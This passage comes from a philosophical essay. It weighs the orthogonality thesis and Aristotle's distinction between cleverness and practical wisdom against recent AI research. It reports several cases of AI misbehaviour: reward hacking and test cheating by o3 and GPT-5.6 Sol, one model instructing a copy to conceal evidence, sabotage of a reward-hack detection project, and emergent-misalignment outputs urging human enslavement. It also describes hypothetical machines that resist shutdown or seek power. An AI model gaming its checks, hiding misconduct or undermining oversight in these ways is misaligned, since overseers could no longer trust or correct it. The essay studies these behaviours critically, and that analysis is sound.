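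It is also unclear whether people revise their *final* goals. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that our final goals might be basic drives, such as the needs for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This seems too simple, because a hunger striker stays hungry but puts something else above eating. Dung's better reply is that even if intelligence and final goals are connected in humans, they may not be in machines, which are very different from us.

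Reflection would protect humanity only if it led to goals that were good for humans. Two soldiers might think hard about the same war, and one might become a pacifist while the other became more devoted to his country. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them. A machine might also question its goal only after it had turned everyone into paperclips.

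Müller and Cannon consider defending the orthogonality thesis by adding that no goal is really better than any other, so reflection can't reveal a better one. They object that people who warn about AI could then say only that extinction is a risk "in my ethics", and couldn't discuss whether another ethics is better. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts that there are objective moral truths, but discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost every day. Someone who doesn't want her children to die also has a reason to worry about the paperclip maximiser, whatever she thinks about objective moral truth.

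### How would an instrumental intelligence get beyond its task?

The orthogonality thesis is easy to accept if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises, but Müller and Cannon ask how a machine with only instrumental intelligence could become dangerous. The program AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level and threatens nobody, because it deals only with the board. To threaten humanity, it would have to consider much more than Go.

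The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. It might conclude that the safest way to get them is to kill all humans. Müller and Cannon say that such a machine has moved into a wider "frame", or view of what is relevant. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep deciding which goals matter as the battle changes. If a machine can think like the general, they don't see why it would stop before asking whether its final goal was worth having.

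Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who make the standard argument expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody switches it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But they apparently don't expect it to realise that winning by good play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit on its thoughts is arbitrary.

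Häggström replies that "can have a thought" could mean either considering a claim or concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether it is better to keep promises, since humans can, but that doesn't mean it would conclude that it is. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept a false claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping promises is better, everything else being equal, is also false, and an intelligent Go player wouldn't believe it.

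This reply is too quick, because most people who say that it is better to keep promises aren't talking about Go. Häggström has a stronger answer for claims whose meaning doesn't depend on the machine's goal. For example, the program could discover that killing everyone would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. This true belief wouldn't change its plans, because its goal is to win at Go. So the line isn't arbitrary. The program can think about honour and promises, and may need to in order to predict how its opponent will react to a bribe, but these thoughts affect what it does only if they help it win.

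Müller and Cannon's general doesn't clearly support them either. She may lose a battle on purpose to win the war, but she never asks whether her country should be fighting it. She is better than the foot soldier at choosing instrumental goals. Their example of an adult playing chess with a small child supports them better. The adult may let the child win because she thinks the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. She seems to have questioned the goal of winning, though an instrumentalist would say that she wanted a pleasant afternoon all along.

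Müller and Cannon are still right that supporters of the standard argument should explain how a machine would come to consider the whole world. Saying that this would help the machine reach its goal doesn't explain how it could do it. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a machine whose intelligence was separate from any values couldn't do it at all, because the real world has too many possible actions and consequences for any computer to work through. On his view, an intelligent agent needs values to judge what is relevant. He thinks that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pick up such values from human writing, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to them.

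Heylighen gives a good reason to doubt that any machine could calculate the best plan for the whole world, but a machine could do enormous damage with a plan that was just good enough. It would need some way of ignoring irrelevant facts, but a bad goal can determine which facts are relevant as easily as a good one can. When Victor was planning to take over the city, he knew he could ignore the foreigners because they had no vote. A machine that learnt from human writing what people care about might likewise use that knowledge to decide which of their reactions to plan for.

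### Does the word matter?

Many people who worry about AI would say that it doesn't matter whether the paperclip maximiser is "intelligent". Bostrom writes that questions about whether a system is rational or justified shouldn't blind us to the possibility that it could fail these standards and still be very powerful. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) recommend a definition like Legg and Hutter's, rather than one modelled on humans, because the effect a machine can have on people and their world matters most.

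One can restate the argument without the word:

1. Engineers might build a machine that could reliably steer the world towards its goal, even when people tried to stop it.
2. Such a machine could have a goal that conflicts with human survival.
3. So building such machines could lead to human extinction.

This version doesn't depend on an ambiguous word, so the charge that the argument is invalid doesn't apply to it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar case in a reply to critics, arguing that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours and that instrumental convergence suggests they will seek power. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and deny only that it would be the kind of general superintelligence the standard argument describes.

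But Müller and Cannon can raise the same question about the new version, arguing that nothing could steer the whole world so reliably without also being able to question its goals, and that anything able to question its goals might well drop a terrible one. If so, a machine that fits the first premise is unlikely to have the goal in the second. Their argument now depends on which abilities go together, which no definition can settle.

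Writers on both sides still sometimes argue from definitions. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a forum post, makes the ability to tell the valuable from the worthless part of the definition of intelligence. By that definition, the paperclip maximiser isn't intelligent, but that doesn't make it any less dangerous. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) takes the opposite view, that intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal and wisdom is the ability to question whether the goal is worth pursuing, so an agent that never questions its goal can still be fully intelligent. This distinction is useful and close to Aristotle's. But the paper supports it partly by appealing to the orthogonality thesis, which won't persuade anyone who doubts that thesis for Müller and Cannon's reasons.

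The word "intelligent" can still affect what people do. A company that believed its new system was more intelligent than its managers might let the system choose the company's aims as well as how to achieve them. If the system had only instrumental intelligence, trusting it with the aims would be a mistake.

### Could a superintelligence be absurdly literal?

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argues that many stories about dangerous machines are incoherent. In one, programmers tell a superintelligence to make people happy, and it forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore says we would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine superintelligent if it does the same.

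Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier disagreed about a similar case. Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise human happiness and pursue it. Yudkowsky objected that a machine trained on pictures of smiling people might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky thought that Hibbard was imagining a reasonable person inside the machine, who could read its instructions and correct obvious mistakes. Loosemore answers that programmers could write checking code that compared the machine's plans with what they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this too, but thought that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore asks why a machine instructed to check with its programmers first would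 do that before checking.

Loosemore's main argument is about fallibility. A superintelligence would know that its concepts were vague, its information incomplete and its reasoning liable to error. If its programmers told it the dopamine plan was a mistake, it would have excellent evidence that something had gone wrong. According to Loosemore, the stories work only if it replies "I don't care", which would mean treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing they weren't. He thinks a machine designed this way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to consider many constraints at once, as human minds do.

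This argument works well against a machine whose goal is to do what its programmers meant, because it has misunderstood them and has reason to correct the mistake. It doesn't work if the machine's goal really is to maximise the number of smiling faces. When the programmers explain that they meant happiness, this machine learns what they intended, but it hasn't made a mistake about how to produce smiling faces. It can allow for its own fallibility by continuing to check its factory designs very carefully.

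A tax lawyer can understand exactly what a law was for and still use a loophole in it, knowing that the legislators never meant to allow this. She may need to understand the law's purpose well to predict when the authorities will object.

Some newer evidence has the same limitation. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests how AI systems would behave in situations from science fiction, argues that its results challenge the orthogonality thesis. According to the paper, machines naturally acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. Common sense would prevent misunderstandings, and the paper attributes 14.8% of the problematic decisions in the stories to misinterpreted instructions. But a machine could know that nobody wants a galaxy full of paperclips and make them anyway. Tests of existing systems also can't show that a system with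 a bizarre goal is impossible.

### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung uses this distinction to answer Müller and Cannon. He grants that a superintelligence might be better than any human at working out what it morally ought to do, and might write excellent papers on ethics. But he says that if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to do what it ought. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, a superintelligence could easily surpass us at it.

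Some philosophers, called moral internalists, hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. If they are right, and there are objective moral truths that a superintelligence could discover, then it seems that the superintelligence would be motivated to act well. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because all three parts are controversial. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in such questions accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, but only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% favoured the opposite view.

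Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other desires can outweigh this motivation. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal in the relevant way, or its desire for paperclips might outweigh its moral motivation.

Dung thinks that even the strong kind of internalism wouldn't protect us. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give splendid advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They say that he isn't sincerely making moral judgements, perhaps because he only means that other people would call an action wrong. They would have to say the same about a machine that said killing was wrong and then killed everyone, but denying that the machine had sincerely made a moral judgement wouldn't prevent the deaths.

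Aristotle could say something similar. He thought a wicked man can't see what is best, and the most promising way to defend this claim about Victor was to say that seeing what is best partly consists in caring about it. On that view, the paperclip maximiser couldn't fully see what is best either, however well it talked about ethics. But the more caring this kind of seeing requires, the less reason there is to think a machine would achieve it just by getting better at prediction and planning.

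Even if the Tall Order were true, the objective moral truth might not be good for humans. Bostrom has considered the possibility that only pleasure matters morally. A machine that acted on this might replace human brains with whatever arrangement of matter produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström concludes that the chance that the Tall Order is true lowers the risk from AI but doesn't remove it.

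### Petersen's argument from complicated goals

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) starts from the fact that most goals are hard to state, without assuming that knowledge makes anyone good. Even "maximise paperclips" is vague. Staples might count, and so might clips too small to hold paper or so flimsy that they would snap at once. It is also unclear whether something still counts as a paperclip if all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips too, so that nobody could ever use it.

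Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so Petersen thinks a superintelligence would have to learn what its goal was. This leads to what he calls "Hume's dilemma". If the machine has a standard for judging its final goal, that standard seems to be its real final goal. If it has no standard, any change it makes to the goal is arbitrary and it hasn't learnt anything. Häggström's reply to Lindenfors used the same idea.

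Petersen answers that the machine would be specifying its goal, as Ruth did when she worked out what being a good friend to Tom required. Its standard would be coherence, which means making its beliefs and goals fit together as well as possible. Coherence rules out, for example, a goal that both requires and forbids clips shorter than 20 nanometres, but Petersen thinks it is too formal to be a goal itself.

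He then argues that coherence would lead the machine to ethics:

1. A coherent agent must cooperate with its future self. The philosopher Sharon Street makes this vivid with Hortense, who ignores future Tuesdays as Parfit's man does. To save money on anaesthetic, Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows that she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag herself there.
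2. Software can copy and alter itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a different machine that carries on its goals.
3. If the machine expects its successors to carry on its goals, it should see itself as carrying on the goals of whoever came before it, including its human designers. It would then make useful paperclips, because those are what the designers wanted.
4. The designers' goals aren't sharply separate from other people's, so the machine would try to find a goal that fits with everyone's. Petersen thinks that this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

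The third step is the weakest. A man may hope that his grandchildren will keep his shop open without thinking that he must adopt his own grandfather's goals. He might discover that his grandfather opened the shop to ruin a neighbour, and feel no need to continue the feud. His plans would still be consistent. Similarly, the paperclip maximiser could try to control its successors while treating its designers' wishes as only a fact about its past.

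A vague goal can also become precise in a way its designers wouldn't like. Victor made his wish to rule the city precise by settling on the treasury, and his plan was coherent. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection to Korsgaard that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula whose aim was to maximise suffering. Petersen hopes to avoid this problem through the machine's beliefs about itself and its designers, but those beliefs help only if the third step works.

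Petersen also admits that some goals may not need any learning. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and this were enough of a goal for a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%, which seems generous given how many steps have to succeed. But he does show that working out a complicated goal takes more than choosing means to a clear one. People who describe a paperclip maximiser usually assume that somebody has already worked out its goal.

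### Are intelligence and morality connected in people?

If intelligent people tended to be good, that might seem to count against the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths, who often lack concern for others. Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other evidence depend on each other. If so, a machine built without the ability to respond to moral considerations might be worse at solving problems in general.

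Railton claims only that the two abilities might naturally develop together, not that a superintelligence would have to be moral. Even this claim goes well beyond the evidence about psychopaths. Human children learn about objects and about other people's feelings with the same brains and in the same families, so a single disorder could easily affect both kinds of learning. The two may not be linked in a machine that learns in a completely different way. A correlation in people would also be compatible with the orthogonality thesis, just as a correlation between height and weight doesn't rule out someone being tall and light.

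Dung thinks the way engineers train machines is better evidence. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward, and engineers can choose very different rewards for the same kind of system. This suggests that skill and goals are largely separate. But he leaves open whether training with any reward at all could make a system good at a wide range of complicated real-world tasks. If only some rewards worked, very capable machines would have a limited range of possible goals, though those goals might still be bad for us.

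### Three philosophical verdicts

For Aristotle, the paperclip maximiser would have something very like cleverness, but not practical wisdom, which is his term for excellence in practical thinking. He wouldn't say that it deliberated well either, because good deliberation has to attain something good. Some of its thinking, such as its mathematical proofs, might still be excellent, since Aristotle thought that people could be good at geometry without being good people. He might hesitate to call it clever in the full sense because, like Daniel, it doesn't set its own goal.

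An instrumentalist would find no fault with the machine's practical reasoning if it chose its means well, though she could fear the machine as much as anyone else. An instrumentalist who followed Williams might add that the machine should think carefully about what counts as a paperclip, since specifying an end is part of reasoning well.

Korsgaard's view implies a harsher verdict than Aristotle's. She argued that having an end means committing oneself to it and taking it to be worth pursuing. If the machine only calculates which action scores best, it doesn't commit itself to anything. It may do what the rule about means requires, but it isn't guided by that rule, and perhaps it isn't reasoning about what to do. A follower of Korsgaard could therefore deny that the machine is an agent and still expect it to win any competition for steel.

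## Are today's AI systems clever, wise or neither?

The paperclip maximiser is imaginary, and a real AI system's goal, if it has one, is harder to identify. The best-known systems of 2026 are large language models. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. Its developers then use reinforcement learning, in which they give it tasks, score the results and adjust it so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely.

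### Does a model aim at its score?

A model trained to get a high score is not necessarily a means-end optimiser whose goal is the score, because a process can select things by a score without producing anything that aims at it. If a gardener keeps seed only from her heaviest pumpkins, she will eventually have plants that grow enormous pumpkins, but none of the plants will be trying to grow heavy ones.

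Even when training produces an aim, it may not be the obvious one. Suppose parents praise a boy whenever he tidies his room. He may grow up wanting praise, or liking tidy rooms, or tidying out of habit without wanting anything in particular. His parents would have praised him just the same in each case, so they can't tell which is true until he lives alone.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a similar test of a program that played a simple video game. During training, the coin it had to collect was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still ran skilfully past the obstacles to the far end and generally ignored the coin. Training had selected it for collecting coins, but it behaved as if its goal were to reach the end of the level.

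A language model might likewise aim at the score, or at something that usually went with a high score, such as work that looks finished. It might also have no steady aim and write like whichever kind of writer the text it is given suggests. The evidence on this is thin. In a discussion of *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggested that reinforcement learning to improve ability creates a drive towards reward or towards appearing good, and that later safety training removes the drive or at least masks it. Another shared this impression but thought the biggest question was how much of the drive is removed and how much is only masked.

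"Means-end optimiser" describes a language model only roughly. The term fits best when someone sets the model to work for hours on a task with a clear measure of success.

### Ends that somebody else imposed

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) offers a way to discuss what these systems do without first deciding whether they want anything. It starts from Aristotle's distinction between things that exist by nature and things that people make. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, so its ends are its own. A bed is for sleeping on only because people made it for that and use it that way. Aristotle repeats Antiphon's remark that if someone planted a bed and it sprouted, it would produce wood, not a bed.

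Fourie treats an AI system as a very complicated artefact whose ends are imposed by people at several levels. These ends can conflict. A company may want subscribers, the training score may favour answers that people enjoy reading, and the user may want to know whether her business plan is hopeless.

Fourie then uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is what must be true if an end is to be reached. Nobody has to build a house, but anyone who does needs bricks and beams or something like them. Similarly, if people give an AI system an end that takes a long time to reach where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary even though no designer asked for it. Fourie takes talk of a system's "pursuit" of resources to describe how it functions, not to imply that it has purposes as people do.

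Unlike a bed, though, an AI agent works out at least some of what its own task needs, much as a carpenter works out what a bed needs. Finding out what an end requires is a large part of what Aristotle meant by cleverness, and the agent does this even if its end came from outside, as Daniel's ends come from his clients.

Fourie concludes that people should manage a system's instrumental goals rather than expect to eliminate them like bugs. This seems too strong. Extra computing power is often useful for a task without being necessary, and Fourie's own suggestion of shortening the period over which a system plans would presumably remove some instrumental goals altogether. Fourie also makes a useful point about accidents. Aristotle describes a man who goes to market for another reason and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Some alarming behaviour by an AI system may likewise come from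 a chance combination of its training, a user's request and the surrounding software, in which case it isn't evidence of a plan.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure of success in a way its designers did not intend. It is the closest thing in today's AI systems to cleverness without practical wisdom.

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published a collection of cases called *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In it, Von Arx, Chan and Barnes reported that OpenAI's model o3 reward hacked in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a larger set of software tasks. They thought the rates differed partly because the model could see exactly how the first set was scored. When they asked o3 afterwards whether its solution had followed the user's intentions, it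 answered no ten times out of ten.

This counts against the idea that o3 had simply misunderstood the task. o3 seems more like the tax lawyer who knows what a law was for and uses the loophole anyway. But asking whether it followed the user's intentions somewhat suggests that it didn't, and o3's ability to answer no afterwards doesn't show that it had considered those intentions while working.

Aristotle discusses a similar gap in Book 7 of the *Ethics*, where he says that weak-willed people may state the right principle much as drunk men recite the verses of Empedocles. Like o3, Simon, who stayed for dinner instead of collecting the levy, would have said that he was doing wrong. But Simon was ashamed, and nothing in the experiment shows anything like shame in o3. Victor is no better a match, since he would have defended his plan. The model's answers don't show whether it has any of the desires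 that made Simon weak-willed rather than wicked.

### Three scores for one model

A year later, reward hacking made it difficult to measure a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at all. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this length is the time the task would take a person, not how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

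METR (2026) counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task didn't allow. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, so the estimate depended on how those attempts were treated.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
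|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend, and from other test results that OpenAI had shared, that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

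METR's usual method is like Aristotle's refusal to call it good deliberation when someone reaches a good end by the wrong means. But the host who served chicken thinking it was fish reached his end partly by luck. A model that exploits a bug may make no such mistake, because its steps do lead to a passing score. They are the wrong means only to the working program the user wanted. In this respect the model is closer to Aristotle's bad man, who calculates correctly and gets what he set out to get.

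Which row best measures cleverness depends on the goal. If the goal is a passing score, the cheating attempts were successes, and Legg and Hutter's formula would count them in full because it includes reward however an agent earns it. If the goal is to do the task as set, they were failures. Neither method shows what the model would have managed without cheating. It may have been able to do some of the tasks properly, and cheating may sometimes have been much easier than doing the work.

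METR also thought the amount of cheating might depend on how the tasks and prompts were worded. OpenAI had a legal right to review and approve METR's report because the report contained confidential information, but METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

METR found it reassuring that people had noticed the bad behaviour. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer such faults, because they might have learnt to avoid detection. This makes practical wisdom hard to test for, since a system that cared about doing the task properly would have a clean record, but so would one clever enough to cheat without leaving a trace.

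### What bad training does to the rest of a model

In the reward-hacking cases, nobody had set out to give the models bad aims. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to do something bad. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. Then they asked it questions unrelated to programming to see what else had changed.

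On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions.

The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. Since the code was the same, the difference must have come from the apparent purpose of writing it. Aristotle thought that people become just or unjust by what they repeatedly do, but that their purpose in doing it also matters.

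Other researchers soon found the same effect with other training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that resembled a "toxic persona" and predicted the bad answers. Training the model on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the change.

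These experiments suggest that training can change a model's apparent aims without ruining its abilities, which is roughly what someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis would expect. But coherence is a low standard, because a model can write clear sentences and still have become worse at planning. The models didn't have to plan anything to say that humans should be enslaved. A model that says this doesn't necessarily have it as an aim, either, since it might be imitating a villain.

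MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, came closer to testing conduct. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, they let a model learn to reward hack on real programming tasks used in training, and it began to behave badly in other ways. Asked to work on code for a project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting greatly reduced the other bad behaviour, though the model went on hacking. As with the security class, the same conduct had a different effect when it no longer seemed like wrongdoing.

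So it may be easier to change these models' aims without changing their skills than to change one aim without changing others. A model that learns one bad habit may acquire several, which is a little like Aristotle's claim that a person who has one of the full virtues has them all. He didn't claim the same about vices, though, and said that some are opposites, such as cowardice and rashness.

### Attempts to build something more than cleverness

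Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It describes the character the company wants the model to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic hopes Claude will be a "genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". It takes good values to mean real care and ethical motivation, together with the "practical wisdom" to apply them skilfully. This combination is close to what Aristotle called full virtue.

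In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic generally favours judgement over rules, because rules can't cover every situation and training on them may teach Claude the wrong lesson. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't help the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. The experiments on flawed code make this worry more plausible, because a narrow habit had a broad effect there too.

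But the constitution also lists a few things that Claude must never do, such as helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. For now, Anthropic also asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its other ethical judgements, because training is imperfect and a model could have mistaken values without knowing it. Aristotle's wise man wouldn't need such an instruction, though a young person who still has to rely on older people's judgement might. Anthropic therefore hopes that Claude will have practical wisdom but doesn't assume that it does.

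Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and Building Wise Machines*, give less attention to values. They think wisdom is what people use on problems they can't solve by analysis, for example because the situation is completely new or the options can't be compared on a common scale. People then rely on rules of thumb and stories, and on metacognition, the monitoring and managing of their own thinking. Metacognition includes knowing the limits of what one knows, considering other people's perspectives and adapting to the context. Johnson and colleagues argue that AI systems are especially weak at metacognition, and that improving it would make them more reliable in new situations, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer.

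By Aristotle's standards, some of what Johnson and colleagues call wisdom is a better kind of cleverness. One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. Another is a political consultant who, to help his candidate win, imagines that the candidate has lost and asks what went wrong. Victor might do that too. This is an excellent way to choose means, but it involves no judgement about whether the candidate deserves to win. Metacognition probably helps people notice that they have bad aims, but it can equally help them pursue those aims.

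*Architectural Wisdom* addresses aims more directly by adding a layer that examines an objective before the rest of the system optimises it. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent told to clean up a store of computer code deletes the tests, removes some inconvenient files and reports success. The code looks tidier but is less reliable, because the programmers relied on the tests to find out when something was broken.

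Before the system acts, the proposed layer would make it settle how far ahead to count consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses nobody could undo. The paper's formula for this is U′ = T(U; H, R, I), where T is the procedure that turns the original objective U into the revised objective U′, given the time horizon H, the people affected R and the irreversible losses I. For the coding agent, H might include next month's repairs, R the colleagues who have to make them, and I the loss of any test that has no copy. A second component checks whether the action is permissible. A third deals with conflicts, if necessary by refusing or asking a human, and a fourth lets people revise the standards.

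The paper's aim is only to make sure that an objective can't leave out time, other people or permanent damage. It doesn't claim that such a machine would be virtuous. The layer would be useful, but it is doubtful that what it does amounts to questioning goals as Clara did. It compares each objective with standards that people gave it, and those standards become a further goal, which it doesn't check. People would still have to supply the practical wisdom, by choosing the standards and revising them well. Similarly, a hospital's checklist for surgeons prevents some terrible mistakes because the people who wrote it worked out what surgeons should check.

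There is little evidence so far that any of these proposals produces practical wisdom. *Architectural Wisdom* gives no formula for T and no experimental results, and its author acknowledges that without them the proposal's effectiveness is only a claim. Johnson and colleagues set out a research programme and don't report making a machine wise. In its constitution, Anthropic describes what it hopes for and says that training may not work as intended.

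The best evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues reversed a bad change in a model's behaviour with a little further training, and MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented one by changing what the model was told. So developers can influence something that looks like character. Finding out whether they can give a model practical wisdom would require a different kind of test, with unfamiliar situations where the decent action scored badly and nobody seemed to be watching. That may be hard to arrange, because METR has noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasons about being in a test.

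### Is there a rule for doing the wise thing?

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons answer no, though not on the grounds that machines would have bad aims. They allow, for the sake of argument, that training on a large collection of good decisions could make a machine behave as if it had natural virtue. They call this "nice teenager level" morality, after the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's contrast between wise adults and nice adolescents, who want to do right but can't always tell what that is.

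They argue that a machine could learn habits but not practical wisdom. Habits are regular, so a machine can learn them as patterns of the form "in these circumstances, do that", but practical wisdom includes knowing when to break the pattern. The only rule that covers every case is to do what the wise person would do, and nobody can program that. Training on examples doesn't help either, in their view, because a machine can only generalise from its examples, and the next situation may differ from them in a way that matters.

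The hardest cases are those where values conflict. Suppose developers train a hospital's system both to respect individual patients and to distribute treatment fairly. When it can't do both, something has to determine which comes first. A third set of examples might teach it this, but that lesson could conflict with something else, and then it would need a fourth set. Not all conflicts are between moral values. Groff and Symons imagine someone who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, then gets a chance to hear a band he has wanted to see all his life. A rigid teenager would say that a promise is a promise, but many adults would forgive him for going.

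Functionalists think that whether something has a mental ability depends on how its internal states work together to respond to the world and guide its actions, not on what it is made of. A functionalist can agree that nobody could write down the rules of practical wisdom. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising a friend's face either, but people can recognise faces, and so can a neural network that has learnt from examples. The argument about a third and fourth set of examples would also apply to Helen. If she needed a separate ability to rank fairness against respect, she might need another to decide when to trust that ranking. Presumably she needs neither, because experience has taught her to weigh fairness and respect together, and the functionalist will ask why experience couldn't teach a machine to do the same.

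Groff and Symons would answer that Helen has a rational power, and that exercising such a power isn't a regular sequence of causes and effects. They acknowledge that anyone who believes in practical wisdom has to accept this kind of metaphysics. That makes their argument much less persuasive to someone who thinks Helen's brain obeys physical laws like everything else. Such a person will reply that either Helen has no practical wisdom or a thing that works in a regular way can have it. But this reply shows only that a wise machine is possible, and gives no reason to think that any existing system ranks values correctly.

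Groff and Symons also expect machines to be conformists that stay close to what is normal in their training data. This fits a model trained only to predict human writing better than it fits one that has also been through reinforcement learning, which can reward methods that were in nobody's examples. Their machine resembles Martha, who meant well but lacked the judgement to carry out her good intentions. In METR's tests, by contrast, the models found effective ways to get something the users hadn't wanted.

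### Intelligent tools

In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) argue that people should regard AI systems as "intelligent tools" for helping human beings to live well, not as possible colleagues or friends. Humans can step back from any goal and ask whether they should be pursuing it. According to Ober and Tasioulas, even people who expect machines with human-level abilities soon still think of intelligence as finding means to a given end.

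They add that virtues depend on the rest of human nature, and that a machine can at best simulate them. They quote Nigel Shadbolt and Roger Hampson, who observe that a bomb-disposal robot lacks the courage of a soldier who defuses a bomb, because it feels no pain and has no fear of death.

Ober and Tasioulas draw their most original argument from one of the worst parts of Aristotle's philosophy, his claim in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. On their reading, these people could follow a complicated plan for reaching a master's goal but couldn't recognise which ends were worth having. Such people resemble Daniel more than anyone in the *Ethics* does. Aristotle also remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

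Aristotle's theory of natural slavery was false, and he had evidence against it, since he admitted that nobody could reliably tell a natural slave from anyone else. Ober and Tasioulas conclude that people shouldn't try to build machines with human-like reason, because it would be wrong to use such machines as tools. They would like machines to have only the sort of ability that Aristotle wrongly thought some people were limited to.

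A functionalist can accept what Shadbolt and Hampson say about the robot. Courage is largely a way of dealing with fear, so something that has nothing to fear can't be brave. But it is less clear that fairness requires fear or a body. Suppose a system that allocated hospital beds kept treating patients fairly when nobody was checking and when favouring the rich would have scored better. Suppose also that it changed its decisions whenever, and only when, it learnt something that altered what was fair. The functionalist would say it was acting for the right reason, even if it felt nothing.

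Ober and Tasioulas don't rule this out for the distant future. They think it would be foolhardy to set limits in advance on what AI could become, and they confine their claims to existing systems and those likely to follow soon. Their 2024 claim that language models lacked anything approaching common sense already needs qualifying, because two years later METR estimated that one could do half of the software tasks that take people around eleven hours, even with every cheating attempt counted as a failure. Their point about goals has held up better, since doing long tasks well doesn't require judging whether they are worth doing.

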